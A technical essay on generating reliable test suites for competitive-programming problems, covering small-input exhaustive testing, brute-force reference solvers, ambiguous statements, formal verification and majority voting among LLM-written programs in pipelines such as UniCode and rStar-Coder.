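Generalizing from inputs of six numbers to inputs of 100,000 requires an assumption. The strong version is that a program that passes every test up to a certain size will also pass all larger tests. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) calls this the regularity hypothesis. The small-scope hypothesis, which is weaker and more plausible, is that most bugs have a small counterexample, so testing all small inputs finds a high proportion of errors. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) credits it to 1996 work by Jackson and Damon.

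The intuition is that many programs do essentially the same thing to a large input as to a small one. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) gives the example of a five-line routine that finds and deletes an item in a linked list. Such a routine is unlikely to be correct for every list of up to 1,007 items and then fail at 1,008. For the programs it covers, the paper's method proves that the inputs that cause failures are small. The subsequence error fits this pattern, since a list of two equal numbers is enough to expose it.

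The intuition fails for a program whose behavior changes with input size. A candidate might use a correct method for up to 64 numbers and a faulty one for longer lists, or reserve memory for 100,000 numbers when the problem allows 200,000. No list of eight numbers would expose either bug.

Researchers have tested the hypothesis by putting small faults into working programs and counting how many of the faults small inputs reveal. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues used the tool Korat to generate every legal input up to a certain size for programs that manage linked data structures. They concluded that exhaustive testing on this scale is feasible.

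Oetsch and colleagues did the same for answer-set programs, in which the programmer writes rules that a solution must satisfy and a solver searches for one. They created up to 300 faulty versions of each program and measured an input's size by the number of different objects in it. For a program that colors a graph so that linked points have different colors, inputs with up to two objects (counting both points and colors) exposed 22% of the faulty versions, rising to 43% with three objects and 95% with four. Some of the altered programs still behaved correctly, so exposing all of them was often impossible.

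Some problems had a sharp threshold in input size. In a labyrinth problem, inputs of size 6 exposed 6% of the faulty versions, inputs of size 7 exposed 7%, and inputs of size 8 exposed 94%. A pipeline that stopped at size 7 would have admitted nearly all of the faulty programs. Increasing the size until no further candidates fail can therefore end the search too early, since the results here were nearly flat just before the jump. Oetsch and colleagues took a plateau as a hint that they had found nearly all the faulty versions, but they then examined remaining versions by hand.

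In *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!*, Chin and Pearce (2021) tested ordinary programs written in Whiley, a language where each function carries a formal description of what it should do. They checked outputs against these descriptions, so they needed no second program. They made 1,826 altered versions of code from 31 small benchmarks and tested them at five input sizes. For 23 of the benchmarks, the medium size gave the best results, with whole numbers from −2 to 2 and lists of at most two items. This is partly because tests at larger sizes exceeded the 60-second limit more often, which counted as failing to find the bug.

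Under every setting, 326 of the altered versions went undetected. Chin and Pearce examined 33 of these by hand and found that only nine contained a bug that testing could detect. If that sample is typical, testing missed about 90 real bugs and caught 1,500, a detection rate of around 94%. Some of the missed bugs needed larger inputs. The tic-tac-toe benchmark has no valid input without a list of nine items. In a calendar program, one alteration changed "day ≤ 29" to "day < 29", which makes no difference unless the inputs include a number as large as 29.

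These results support the use of small inputs, but the faults were mostly single changes to an operator, a constant or a rule. A language model can choose an entirely wrong method, and the smallest input that exposes the error may then be larger. There is also no general way to determine what size is safe. Oetsch and colleagues proved that even for a restricted class of answer-set programs, no algorithm can always decide whether passing all tests up to a given size implies that the program is correct.

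### What small inputs cannot reveal

Some failures, such as integer overflow, depend on input size. If a problem allows 200,000 numbers of up to a million each, a sum can reach 200 billion, far beyond the limit of a signed 32-bit integer. Exceeding that limit takes at least 2,148 numbers, many more than any 2ⁿ search can handle. If values can reach a billion, however, three of them are enough. Small inputs should therefore include short lists of extreme values as well as lists with many ties, and the brute-force solver should use integers large enough to avoid overflow.

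Tests on small inputs can also miss a loss of precision. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216. If a program keeps a running total in this format and adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216 and the count stops rising. Totals on small inputs usually stay well below this point.

Hash collisions become likely only when there are many items. A program may compare long texts quickly by converting each one to a number below a billion, called a hash, and treating texts with the same hash as equal. Ten texts form 45 pairs, so with well-mixed hashes the chance of a false match is about one in 20 million. 100,000 texts form about five billion pairs, which would produce about five false matches on average.

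Recursion depth is another limit. A recursive function calls itself, and each unfinished call takes up memory. By default, Python stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls, so a solver that makes one nested call per number in its input works on a list of 12 numbers but crashes on a list of 2,000.

Zhou and colleagues have their model generate large inputs that target overflow, precision and hash collisions, in addition to the exhaustive small ones. In their experiment on 720 recent contest problems, the full test suites accepted 1.3% of incorrect programs. The suites accepted 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs and 1.6% without the random and extreme ones. These differences are small, and each figure has a margin of error of 0.2 points, but they suggest that each kind of input catches some incorrect programs that the other misses.

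Small inputs also don't reveal which programs are too slow. In another of UniCode's problems, the seed problem is to find the largest product of any selection from fewer than 13 numbers, and the new version requires exactly K numbers from a list of up to 200. Programs by Qwen and Llama models tried every combination, as a brute-force solver does, so they would pass the check on small inputs. With 200 numbers and K = 100, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ combinations. These programs run out of time before they can print a wrong answer, but that leaves fewer answers for the majority vote on large inputs.

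## When the brute-force solver or the problem statement is wrong

The brute-force solver provides the expected outputs for small inputs and determines which candidate programs vote on the large ones. It is simpler than a fast program, but a language model still writes it from a problem statement that a model also wrote, and either the solver or the statement can be wrong.

### Four kinds of fault

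This table uses the largest-sum problem again, with the list 2, −5, 3, 1, for which the right answer is 4. Each row describes a different faulty setup.

| Fault | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Coding bug | The program doesn't reset its running sum when it moves to the next starting point | 5 |
| Misreading | It adds up any numbers, not only neighboring ones | 6 |
| Omitted cases | It never tries a run that ends at the last number | 3 |
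| Statement with two readings | The statement doesn't say whether an empty selection counts | 4 |

In the last row, the two readings give different answers only when every number is negative, as in −3, −1, −2. The answer is 0 if an empty selection counts and −1 if it doesn't. Both are defensible unless the statement includes the words "one or more", which rule out the empty selection.

It often helps to have the solver print the numbers behind its answer. The program with the coding bug can't do this, because no run adds up to 5. The misreading produces 2, 3, 1, which aren't all neighbors. The program that omits cases prints the single number 3, which is a valid run, so the fault is visible only when another program finds 3, 1. When a problem asks for a maximum, omitting cases can only make the answer too small. With the unclear statement, each program's numbers are correct under the reading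 it implements. If a problem asks for a count, the solver can list what it counted on a tiny input.

Having a model rewrite the solver will usually remove a coding bug, but a misreading may well come back, especially if the seed problem had a different rule at that point. When the statement has two readings, new solvers can keep disagreeing, and no expected output is right for the disputed inputs. Any label the pipeline chooses will fail programs that followed the other reading.

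### What happens to the pool

A brute-force solver that is wrong on even one small input excludes every correct candidate. If no candidate has the same fault, the pool is empty and the failure is easy to notice. But if the solver prints 0 for −3, −1, −2 and three of the ten candidates do too, those three can become the trusted pool. They then all print 0 on every long all-negative list, so there is no disagreement in the vote to reveal the error.

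Here is a hypothetical batch of 100 problems, each with one brute-force solver and ten candidates. The numbers are invented.

| Brute-force solver | Candidates | Problems | Trusted pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | At least one is right | 80 | Correct on the small inputs |
| Right | All are wrong | 12 | Empty |
| Wrong | None has the same fault | 5 | Empty |
| Wrong | Some have the same fault | 3 | Only faulty candidates |

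Seventeen problems have empty pools, but the brute-force solver caused only five of these. The other 83 problems appear to have succeeded, but three of them (3.6%) have wrong labels.

Comparing the excluded candidates with each other can help show whether the brute-force solver is wrong. If eight of them agree on every small input and differ from the solver on a few, either the solver is wrong or the eight share a fault. If their outputs all differ, the problem is probably just hard. The comparison is worth making even when some candidates survive, because it is suspicious if only two match the solver while eight excluded candidates agree with each other.

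### When to redraw the solver and when to drop the problem

Responding to an empty pool by generating new brute-force solvers until some candidates pass risks accepting wrong candidates on the 12 problems where the original solver was right. If each new solver has an independent 5% chance of making the same mistake as the candidates, ten redraws have a 40% chance of producing at least one solver that passes them.

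A safer rule is to compare brute-force solvers with each other and to fix the number of attempts in advance:

1. Redraw if the pool is empty, or if a block of excluded candidates that agree with each other is larger than the pool. Two different models each write a new brute-force solver from the final statement alone, without the seed problem or the candidates' code.
2. If the two new solvers match each other but not the old one, replace the old one and run all the original candidates through the filter again.
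3. If all three match, keep the old solver and generate more candidates. If none passes, drop the problem, or keep only its small inputs.
4. If the two new solvers differ, examine the shortest input that separates them. If one has a clear bug, replace it once. If both outputs follow from a reasonable reading, rewrite the sentence and start again with new programs.
5. If the solvers still disagree after a second round, drop the problem.

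This rule comes from the reasoning above, not from an experiment. It would probably recover most of the five problems with a faulty solver and an empty pool. It would also flag some of the three hidden failures, but it would miss a failure where all ten candidates shared the solver's fault.

### AutoCode's remaining errors

AutoCode's 94% result means that in about one in 17 problems that passed a check like this, the fast solution agreed with the brute-force solution but human experts still judged it wrong.

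This can happen either because both programs contain the same mistake or because the brute-force program is right but times out on every input that would expose the other program's mistake. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the errors were of each kind, which matters because the remedies differ. A second brute-force solver from another model could expose a shared mistake, while timeouts call for different inputs or a somewhat faster trusted program.

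The share of problems with entirely correct labels could also be lower than 94%, because the experts' rubric tolerates minor implementation errors. A program with an off-by-one error can count as correct and still print wrong labels.

### Wrong references in human contests

Human setters make the same mistakes, sometimes even when they have a brute-force solver. maomao90 (2025), in *I am very sorry for Codeforces Round 1048 D2D/D1B*, apologized for a problem about sorting a list by swapping either two neighbors or two numbers with exactly one number between them. The task was to decide whether the second kind of swap reduces the number of operations needed. If only one swap of the second kind is allowed, it helps exactly when the list contains three numbers in decreasing order, not necessarily side by side.

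While adapting an easier version of the problem, maomao90 removed the "only once" condition to make the statement cleaner, thinking the solution would stay the same. But the list 3, 4, 1, 2 has no three decreasing numbers, and two of the longer swaps sort it (3 with 1, then 4 with 2). Sorting it with neighbor swaps takes four.

The brute-force solver didn't catch this because it relied on the same claim as the fast solution and only checked every triple, slowly, for a decreasing one. The earlier version had a real exponential search, which maomao90 didn't redo for the new statement. Such a search would have found the error on lists of four numbers, where the claim fails for just one of the 24 orderings (3, 4, 1, 2). One commenter's advice was to "always write the purest brute force solution".

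UniCode's rule changes carry the same risk, since they also alter one condition of a known problem. A model that has memorized the seed's solution may write a brute-force solver that uses the seed's shortcut. An auditor should check that the solver carries out the operations in the statement rather than testing for a pattern that supposedly gives the same answer.

The judges' solution to a problem at a 2025 ICPC regional contest missed a possibility, as described in *A Few Afterthoughts of ECNA 2025* (2025), a proctor's blog post. In the problem, a candidate who is second in an election wants to win in as few elimination rounds as possible. A team asked about the vote counts 3, 7, 8, 9, 80 and 100. The greedy method eliminates one candidate per round, gives those votes to the second-placed candidate, and needs four rounds. The team instead split the last-placed candidate's three votes so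 that the next three candidates had nine each. All three then dropped out together, and the second-placed candidate won in round two with 107 of the 207 votes.

The proctor's greedy program passed the judges' tests. Two top teams from MIT failed the problem badly while other teams passed on their first attempt, so wrong labels can evidently do the most harm to the strongest solvers.

Testing against a correct brute-force solver can also miss errors. KAN (2017) reported in *Situation with Round 421 problem div. 1A/div. 2C* that the author's solution to a Codeforces problem was wrong even though the organizers had several testers, a correct brute-force solver and stress testing. The author's solution and the brute-force solver agreed on all the small tests. The error surfaced only when the organizers added an input that a contestant had used to attack another contestant's program. Hours later,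 KAN still had no solution that seemed undoubtedly correct. After another Codeforces round, isaf27 wrote that the main solution to one problem had a mistake and that the organizers no longer knew a correct solution.

In all these cases, contestants or readers were checking the work, and many of them had a strong motive to object. An automatic pipeline has no such checkers unless its operators publish the problems and invite complaints.

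### Unclear statements in generated problems

Zheng and colleagues give an example of a generated problem whose statement has two defects. In it, a character called Chef runs exactly two recruitment campaigns, each on a stretch of neighboring districts, with at least K districts between them. He then leads the recruits on an expedition, and the task is to find the smallest group he must bring himself.

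The seed problem required at least K + 2 districts, which leaves room for both campaigns. The new problem allows inputs with only one district, where two separate campaigns are impossible, and its statement doesn't define the output for that case. A validator that follows the stated limits would accept such an input even though it has no defined correct output.

The other defect concerns districts with negative values. The statement says that if the total is negative, Chef "would of course choose intervals giving non-negative sum". If there are two districts with values −5 and −3, and K is 0, the only possible total is −8. One program may use −8, while another may read the remark as allowing 0. If the expedition needs two people to get past its only obstacle, Chef must bring ten people under the first reading and two under the second. Running more solvers can reveal the disagreement, but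 a majority for ten wouldn't make it the right answer.

Flawed problems seem to be uncommon in UniCode overall. Experts judged 111 of 113 problems valid (98.2%), and the main cause of invalidity was minor ambiguity about the output. But when the team examined 115 problems that no model had solved, it removed nine (8%) for ambiguous examples or flawed tests. The two reviews may have used different standards, but a higher rate among unsolved problems is unsurprising, because a problem with wrong expected outputs looks like an extremely hard one. When time for manual review is limited, the unsolved problems are a good place to start.

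### Sample cases

Running the brute-force solver on the statement's sample inputs takes almost no effort. This is a good test for an old contest problem, because many people have already read and used the samples. It is weaker for a generated problem, where the samples may come from the same model as the statement and the solver.

Zhou and colleagues print a problem whose sample is wrong. The task is to place as many restaurants as possible from two rival chains, A and B, at the junctions of a network. Each chain needs at least one restaurant. Neighboring junctions can't have different chains, and junctions two steps apart can't have the same one.

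In the first sample, five junctions form a line, and the stated maximum is three restaurants. But the arrangement A, A, empty, B, B has four and obeys both rules. A brute-force solver could find it by trying all 243 ways to fill the five junctions. Zhou and colleagues present this as a case where a model couldn't solve the problem it wrote, so it isn't one of the errors that survived their filter. Still, it shows that a mismatch with a sample isn't enough reason to reject a solver, because the sample may be wrong. Someone has to work through that case to check.

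Samples are also weak evidence of what an unclear sentence means. Both readings of the largest-sum problem give 4 for the list 2, −5, 3, 1. The problem's writer can settle the meaning by adding an all-negative list as a sample and explaining its output.

### Checking that the statement can be solved as written

A pipeline can also test the statement itself. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, describe what they call a validity gate. They started from problems with solutions that they had checked by hand, and a model rewrote the statements to make them harder to recognize without changing the answers. Each rewrite had to pass these checks:

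1. The reference solution reproduces the output of every example in the new statement.
2. Any added constraint holds for all the original test inputs, and the input format, output format and limits stay the same.
3. A model that isn't among those the rewriting was meant to defeat solves the problem from the new statement and passes basic tests.
4. A model from a different company than the rewriter scores the statement from 0 to 5 on four criteria. It needs at least 4 for being unambiguous, 4 for completeness and 3 for naturalness, and a full 5 for asking the same question as the original.

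A statement that fails an earlier step is rejected even if it scores high in the last one. Even so, when three annotators reviewed 480 accepted statements, the majority found 20 of them (4.2%) unfaithful to the original, and the team removed them. The benchmark has 2,114 statements, so more than 1,600 had no such review. At the same rate, roughly 70 of those would be unfaithful.

The gate needs a trusted solution for the first and third checks, which a new problem doesn't have. The brute-force solver can replace it in the first check, with the caveat about samples. For the third, an outside model could write a program from the statement, and the pipeline could compare its outputs with the brute-force solver's on small inputs. It is better to ask the model only for a second brute-force solver, because requiring a fast program would throw out the problems that are too hard for it. One commenter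 on Round 1048 proposed nearly the same thing for human contests. A language model would write a brute-force solver from the final statement, and the setters would get an alert if its outputs differed from theirs.

A model can sometimes write a correct brute-force program for a problem that it can't otherwise solve. He et al. describe a card game problem where Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to write a correct solution directly, but its brute-force program produced correct outputs for inputs of size 10 or less. This is only one example, and it comes from an older model.

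The scoring step needs more caution. Zhou and colleagues found that ratings of problem quality by OpenAI's o3 had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of human experts, but 0.72 with those of GPT-4o. A model may be better at spotting ambiguity, such as a missing rule, than at rating quality, but the result is still a reason not to treat agreement between two model reviewers as confirmation. Two programs that print different outputs for the same short list are better evidence, because a person can check that case by hand.

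### Formally verified references

A formal proof can rule out coding bugs and omitted cases on inputs of every permitted size. Someone first writes a specification, an exact description of valid inputs and correct outputs. Software then checks a proof that the program meets it for every valid input. For the largest-sum problem, the specification could require that the output is the sum of some run of one or more numbers and that no run has a larger sum. The proof would cover lists of 200,000 numbers as well as lists of three, so the fast program could supply all the labels without a vote.

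The specification itself may also be wrong. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) presents a collection of 1,006 contest problems with specifications, programs and checked proofs. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The original specification didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted outputs such as −9 and −8. Another problem asks for a combination of burgers that uses up all the ingredients, or an empty list if there is none. Its specification allowed an empty list even when a combination existed. A valid proof can't expose such gaps, because a correct program also satisfies a specification that is too loose.

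Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1%. They found 60 of the errors by turning specifications into programs and running them on deliberately wrong outputs, and human reviewers found the other 72. A pipeline without a reference solution can use part of this method. If a problem is supposed to have one correct answer, but the specification accepts two different outputs for the same input, either the specification is incomplete or the problem has several correct answers.

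Xie and colleagues also used programs that contest websites had accepted, so a proof that such a program meets the specification is good evidence that the specification doesn't exclude correct answers. A new problem has no official judge, so its specification is one more interpretation of the statement. If a model interprets the statement as allowing an empty selection, it can write that into the specification and then prove that a program printing 0 for −3, −1, −2 is correct.

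Proofs also restrict the choice of problems. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mostly because their verification tool didn't support the necessary language features or data structures. They attempted the remaining 1,360 but did not succeed on 354 in the time allowed, which was 20 minutes for a coding agent and another 20 with human help.

The best model tested, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct specification for 57% of the problems. Given a correct specification and program, it completed the proof for 14% of problems on the first attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, it completed 48.5% of the proofs after ten rounds of repair using the verifier's error messages. These rates are probably out of date because stronger models have since come out, and proofs should keep getting easier to produce. The specification will still need checking against the problem statement, and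 independently written brute-force solvers are a practical way to do that on small inputs.

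## Taking a majority vote on large inputs

When a test input is too large for the brute-force solver, UniCode gets the label from a vote among the programs in the trusted pool. The vote works as follows:

1. Every program in the trusted pool runs on the input. Software saves its output, or records that it crashed or ran out of time.
2. The software groups equal outputs, using the problem's comparison rule (exact text, a tolerance for decimals, or a checker).
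3. It counts the programs in each group.
4. If one group has more than half of the votes, its output becomes the label. Otherwise the input goes to the adjudicator.

Zheng and colleagues are slightly unclear about which solvers vote. One sentence assigns the large inputs to the trusted pool, and the next describes a strict majority "among the N optimized solvers", which could also mean all the candidates. Suppose four of ten candidates are in the pool and all four print the same output. Their votes are unanimous if only the pool votes, but fall short of a strict majority if all ten candidates vote. They almost certainly mean the pool, because their pipeline diagram shows only the "remaining solvers" running on large inputs.

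### Earlier uses of agreement

Pipelines used agreement between programs to check test inputs before anyone tried using it to label new problems. In 2022, the pipeline for CodeContests, the dataset used to train the code-writing system AlphaCode, ran 30 correct solutions on each mutated test input and kept the input only if all 30 printed the same output. Because the solutions were already trusted, their agreement was a check on the input, though many invalid inputs still passed.

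AlphaCode also grouped its own candidate programs by their outputs and submitted one from the largest group first. Here nobody knew which programs were correct, and a group's size served as evidence that its programs were correct.

HardTests collects up to eight human-written solutions per problem and looks for two that give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs. This rule is looser than the one in CodeContests, and it is easy to satisfy because eight programs form 28 pairs. It is reasonable for solutions that people wrote for published problems, but two matching programs out of eight would be weak evidence if a language model had written them all.

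Another method, CodeT, has a language model write complete test cases, including the outputs, and uses them to rank candidate programs. Its weakness is that working out the right output is often as hard as solving the problem, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*. With voting, the model only has to supply inputs and programs.

### Strict majority or plurality

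*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, describes a pipeline that produces problems, solutions and tests for training models. The pipeline labels each input with the most common output, even if it has less than a majority of the votes.

Suppose seven programs run on a long list. Three print 81,250, one prints 81,249, one prints 79,003, and two run out of time.

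| Rule | Votes for 81,250 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3, the most of any output | 81,250 |
| Strict majority of the programs that finished | 3 of 5 | 81,250 |
| Strict majority of the whole pool | 3 of 7 | None |

A plurality vote is more reliable when wrong programs rarely give the same answer. When the answer can be any number up to 200 million, three programs with unrelated bugs will hardly ever print the same wrong one. But if the answer is "Yes" or "No", any two wrong programs must agree. Requiring a strict majority adds little protection in that case, because if nine programs all finish, one answer must get at least five votes. For these yes-or-no problems, a pipeline could require a larger majority, such as eight of nine.

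The margin of a vote is some evidence of whether the winning answer is correct. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models each wrote a program for each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval+ benchmark. On 147 problems, all four programs behaved identically on a shared set of inputs, and the agreed program passed separate tests 95.2% of the time. On the other 17, a program from the largest group passed only 52.9% of the time. That is seven failures on the unanimous problems and eight on the split ones, so almost half of the failures occurred on problems where all four programs agreed.

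### Programs that crash or run out of time

The table above also shows that a label can depend on how the pipeline counts failures. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of language models that classify legal documents, keeps invalid answers in the denominator, which makes a majority harder to reach. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) instead remove every program that fails on any input before counting votes, and *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) follows the same method. UniCode's formula counts solvers rather than finished runs, so taken literally it keeps failures in the denominator.

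Excluding failed programs from the vote produces more labels, but some of them rest on very few programs. If six of nine programs time out on the largest inputs and the other three agree, the result looks unanimous. The three that finished may well use the same fast method and could share its faults. It is safer to keep failures in the denominator, or at least to record how many programs produced each label.

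A crash usually means that a program has a bug, whereas a timeout reveals little about the answer the program would have printed. The pipeline computes each label only once, so it can give the voters much more time than it gives the models it tests. In UniCode, the time limit for a problem is three times the running time of the fastest validated solution. If that solution takes 0.4 seconds, the limit is 1.2 seconds, and a correct program that needs 2 seconds would fail the test even though its vote is still useful for choosing the label.

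Programs that crash or time out must not be counted as agreeing on an output. Ma and colleagues record every crash and timeout with the same symbol and then group programs with equal results, so their formula, taken literally, makes "failed" the winning result whenever most programs time out. They use the formula to choose between programs, but anyone who reuses it to establish expected outputs has to exclude the group of failed programs.

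Majority voting can also fail when programs print nothing, because their empty outputs all match. When Wu and colleagues had 150 of their generated problems checked by hand, the voted labels were right for only 87.3%. Of the wrong labels, 94% came from problems that asked for a function but didn't specify any printed output, which left the tests with empty expected outputs. The team has since added a filter that rejects these tests.

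### How many programs a vote needs

The brute-force check can leave a pool of any size. A strict majority of one program is simply that program's output, and a strict majority of two means that both agree. To see what more programs add, suppose that each solver is right with probability p on a given input and that errors are independent, meaning that one solver's mistake makes another's no more likely. With n solvers, the chance of a correct majority is

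Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k solvers are right. For five solvers that are each right 80% of the time, there are three ways to get a correct majority:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- All five are right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

Together that makes 94.2%. This is the calculation behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to a choice between two answers. If every voter is right more than half of the time and errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

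Here are the results for other pool sizes, still with p = 0.8 and in the worst case, where all the wrong solvers print the same output.

| Solvers | Correct majority | Wrong majority | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 2.7% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

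Even-sized pools assign labels less often. Adding a fourth solver cuts wrong labels from 10.4% to 2.7% but leaves 15.4% of the inputs without a label. Three is the smallest pool in which correct programs can outvote a wrong one, so a pipeline should at least flag labels that come from one or two programs.

When voters are usually wrong, the theorem reverses, and a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. Five solvers that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct strict majority only 31.7% of the time. Solvers can easily be this inaccurate on hard problems, and the brute-force check helps by removing bad ones before the vote. A plurality vote also does better here if the wrong answers differ from one another. When no two wrong solvers agree, two right ones are enough to win, and at least two of the five are right 66.3% of the time.

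The calculation also treats all solvers as equally good, but weaker solvers can outvote a strong one. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the best of the four models passed 93.3% of the problems alone, while the consensus of all four passed 90.9%.

The most important assumption behind a majority vote is that the voters' errors are independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, gives the majority's accuracy as 3p² − 2p³ when three independent voters are each right with probability p, which is 89.6% for p = 0.8. In its model of correlated errors, the majority's accuracy falls steadily towards p as the correlation rises, so three voters who always make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves a version of Condorcet's result for coding agents and notes that no proof can justify treating failures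 as independent. In its data, a majority of the agents failed in 23 of 55 cases, which doesn't fit that assumption.

### What larger pools gained in practice

Wu and colleagues measured how the number of solutions in a majority vote affects its accuracy, using problems with known answers. They sampled 500 problems from TACO-verified, a collection of contest problems, and kept 20 test inputs for each. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote 4, 8 or 16 solutions per problem, and the team compared the most common output for each input with the known one.

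The last column of this table shows the accuracy we would expect if the solutions erred independently. Under the strict-majority formula, an accuracy of 94.39% with four solutions means each solution is right about 89.6% of the time. The predictions for 8 and 16 solutions use this 89.6% figure.

| Solutions | Measured label accuracy | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39% | 94.39% (starting point) |
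| 8 | 94.73% | 99.4% |
| 16 | 95.13% | 99.99% |

Quadrupling the number of programs reduced the error rate only from 5.61% to 4.87%. If the programs failed independently, nearly all the errors would have disappeared. Calculating with a plurality instead of a majority doesn't explain the gap, because the predicted accuracy is even higher when wrong answers differ from one another.

The most likely explanation is that the solutions share mistakes, because one model wrote them all. Some of the apparent errors could also come from problems with several correct answers, where the vote picks a valid output that differs from the stored one. More votes wouldn't fix either cause. For problems from the contest site CodeChef, accuracy was 92.80% at all three pool sizes.

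The figure for four solutions is itself uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, also on 500 TACO-verified problems, four R1 solutions reached only 89.91%, about 4.5 points lower, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. That difference is six times the gain from using 16 solutions instead of 4.

### Voting on each test or on the whole set

UniCode and X-Coder hold a separate vote for each test input. rStar-Coder uses a stricter rule called mutual verification. The reasoning model QWQ-32B writes 16 solutions to a new problem, and all of them run on the same set of at least 50 inputs. If a majority print identical outputs on the entire set, the pipeline accepts both the outputs and the programs that produced them. The argument is that wrong programs tend to go wrong in different ways, so they are unlikely to match each other on every input.

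The two rules can give different results for the same programs. Suppose five programs attempt the largest-sum problem on a set of 50 inputs. Programs A and B are right every time. C fails only on the all-negative list, D only on the list with the largest sums, and E only on the list with a single number. With a separate vote on each input, the right output always gets at least four of the five votes, so all 50 labels are correct. Under the whole-set rule, only A and B agree on all 50 outputs, and two of five isn't a majority, so the problem is dropped.

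Small error rates have a large effect under the whole-set rule. If a program has an independent 1% chance of an error on each input, it gets all 50 right only about 60% of the time, so on average fewer than ten of 16 such programs would match on all 50.

*rStar-Coder* discards a problem if fewer than 60% of the 16 solutions agree, so at least ten must match. For problems derived from harder Codeforces problems, the cutoff is 40%, or seven of 16, which is less than a majority. Two groups of seven could both reach that cutoff, so anyone who copies this rule should also require the winning group to be larger than any other.

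Microsoft's researchers measured label accuracy on 64 expert-written problems with trusted solutions and a total of 3,150 test inputs. They ran QWQ-32B's solutions on each input and compared the majority output with the trusted solution's. The majority output was right 96.8% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% were right.

This is good evidence that running programs works better than asking a model for outputs. It is weaker evidence for the whole-set rule, because the experiment as described takes a vote on each input. QWQ-32B may also have seen the existing test problems in training, so accuracy on new problems could be lower.

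An accuracy of 96.8% leaves about 100 wrong labels, and the number of problems they affect depends on how they are distributed. With around 49 inputs per problem, all the wrong labels could belong to two or three problems. If they were spread at random, only about a fifth of the problems would have entirely correct labels, and the tests for the rest would reject every correct program.

The whole-set rule also discards many problems. *rStar-Coder* kept 380,560 of 1,565,632 synthetic problems, or 24%. Some of the others were unsolvable and some were too hard for QWQ-32B, but the filter doesn't distinguish between them. It kept only 7% of the problems derived from the International Olympiad in Informatics, compared with 34% of those from the USA Computing Olympiad. Difficulty can't be the only cause, since the figure for LeetCode, a site with many easier problems, was also 7%. This loss is easier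 to accept in training data than in a benchmark, which needs the hardest problems.

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with a version of the whole-set rule on 80 existing problems. Their full pipeline had a suite correctness of 94.5%, against 86.9% for the whole-set version. Most of the advantage seems to come from the brute-force check rather than the way they count votes, because separate votes scored 86.7% without the check and 93.8% with it. The comparison is imperfect because the whole-set version used only random inputs, but it suggests that the choice of voters matters much more than the choice between these two rules.

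When each test is voted on separately, the finished labels may not match any single program. If program A is wrong on one test and program B on another, the majority can correct both. But if the problem statement has two readings, some labels could follow one reading and some the other, and then no program that follows a single reading would pass. An easy safeguard is to run the pool on the finished suite and examine the problem by hand if no program matches every label.

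Launer and colleagues study a compromise called functional majority voting, which chooses a single program but gives credit for partial agreement. On each input, a program scores one point for every other program that produces the same output, and the program with the highest total wins. In the five-program example, A matches B on 50 inputs and each of the other three on 49, for a score of 197. C matches A and B on 49 inputs each, and D and E on 48 each, for 194. The method therefore picks A or B, whereas the whole-set rule found no majority. The chosen program's outputs could then serve as a consistent set of labels.

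On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, a small Qwen model solved an average of 30.8% of the problems with a single attempt. Picking one of 64 attempts by functional majority voting raised this to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 attempts was right for 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved a bit more than half of the possible gain. But Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs, and voting on generated inputs might work less well.

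### Which inputs make a vote informative

If seven of ten programs initialize their best sum to 0, their outputs differ from those of the other three only on an all-negative list. On any other list, the label is correct, but the vote doesn't show which programs are right.

Ma and colleagues, from Renmin University of China and Alibaba's Qwen team, found that random generators rarely produce inputs that distinguish between programs. They had a Qwen model write 64 solutions per problem and used votes on different sets of inputs to pick the best one. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), voting on 16 of the official test inputs picked correct programs more often than voting on 64 random ones.

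They then trained a model to search for separating inputs. Given a problem and two candidate programs, the model runs code to study their behavior and writes a generator for an input on which they should differ. During training, it earns 1 point if the two outputs differ, 0 if they match, and −1 if the input is invalid. The next table shows how often the selected program was correct when the vote used 512 inputs of each kind.

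| Benchmark | No vote | Random inputs | Searched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| Codeforces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

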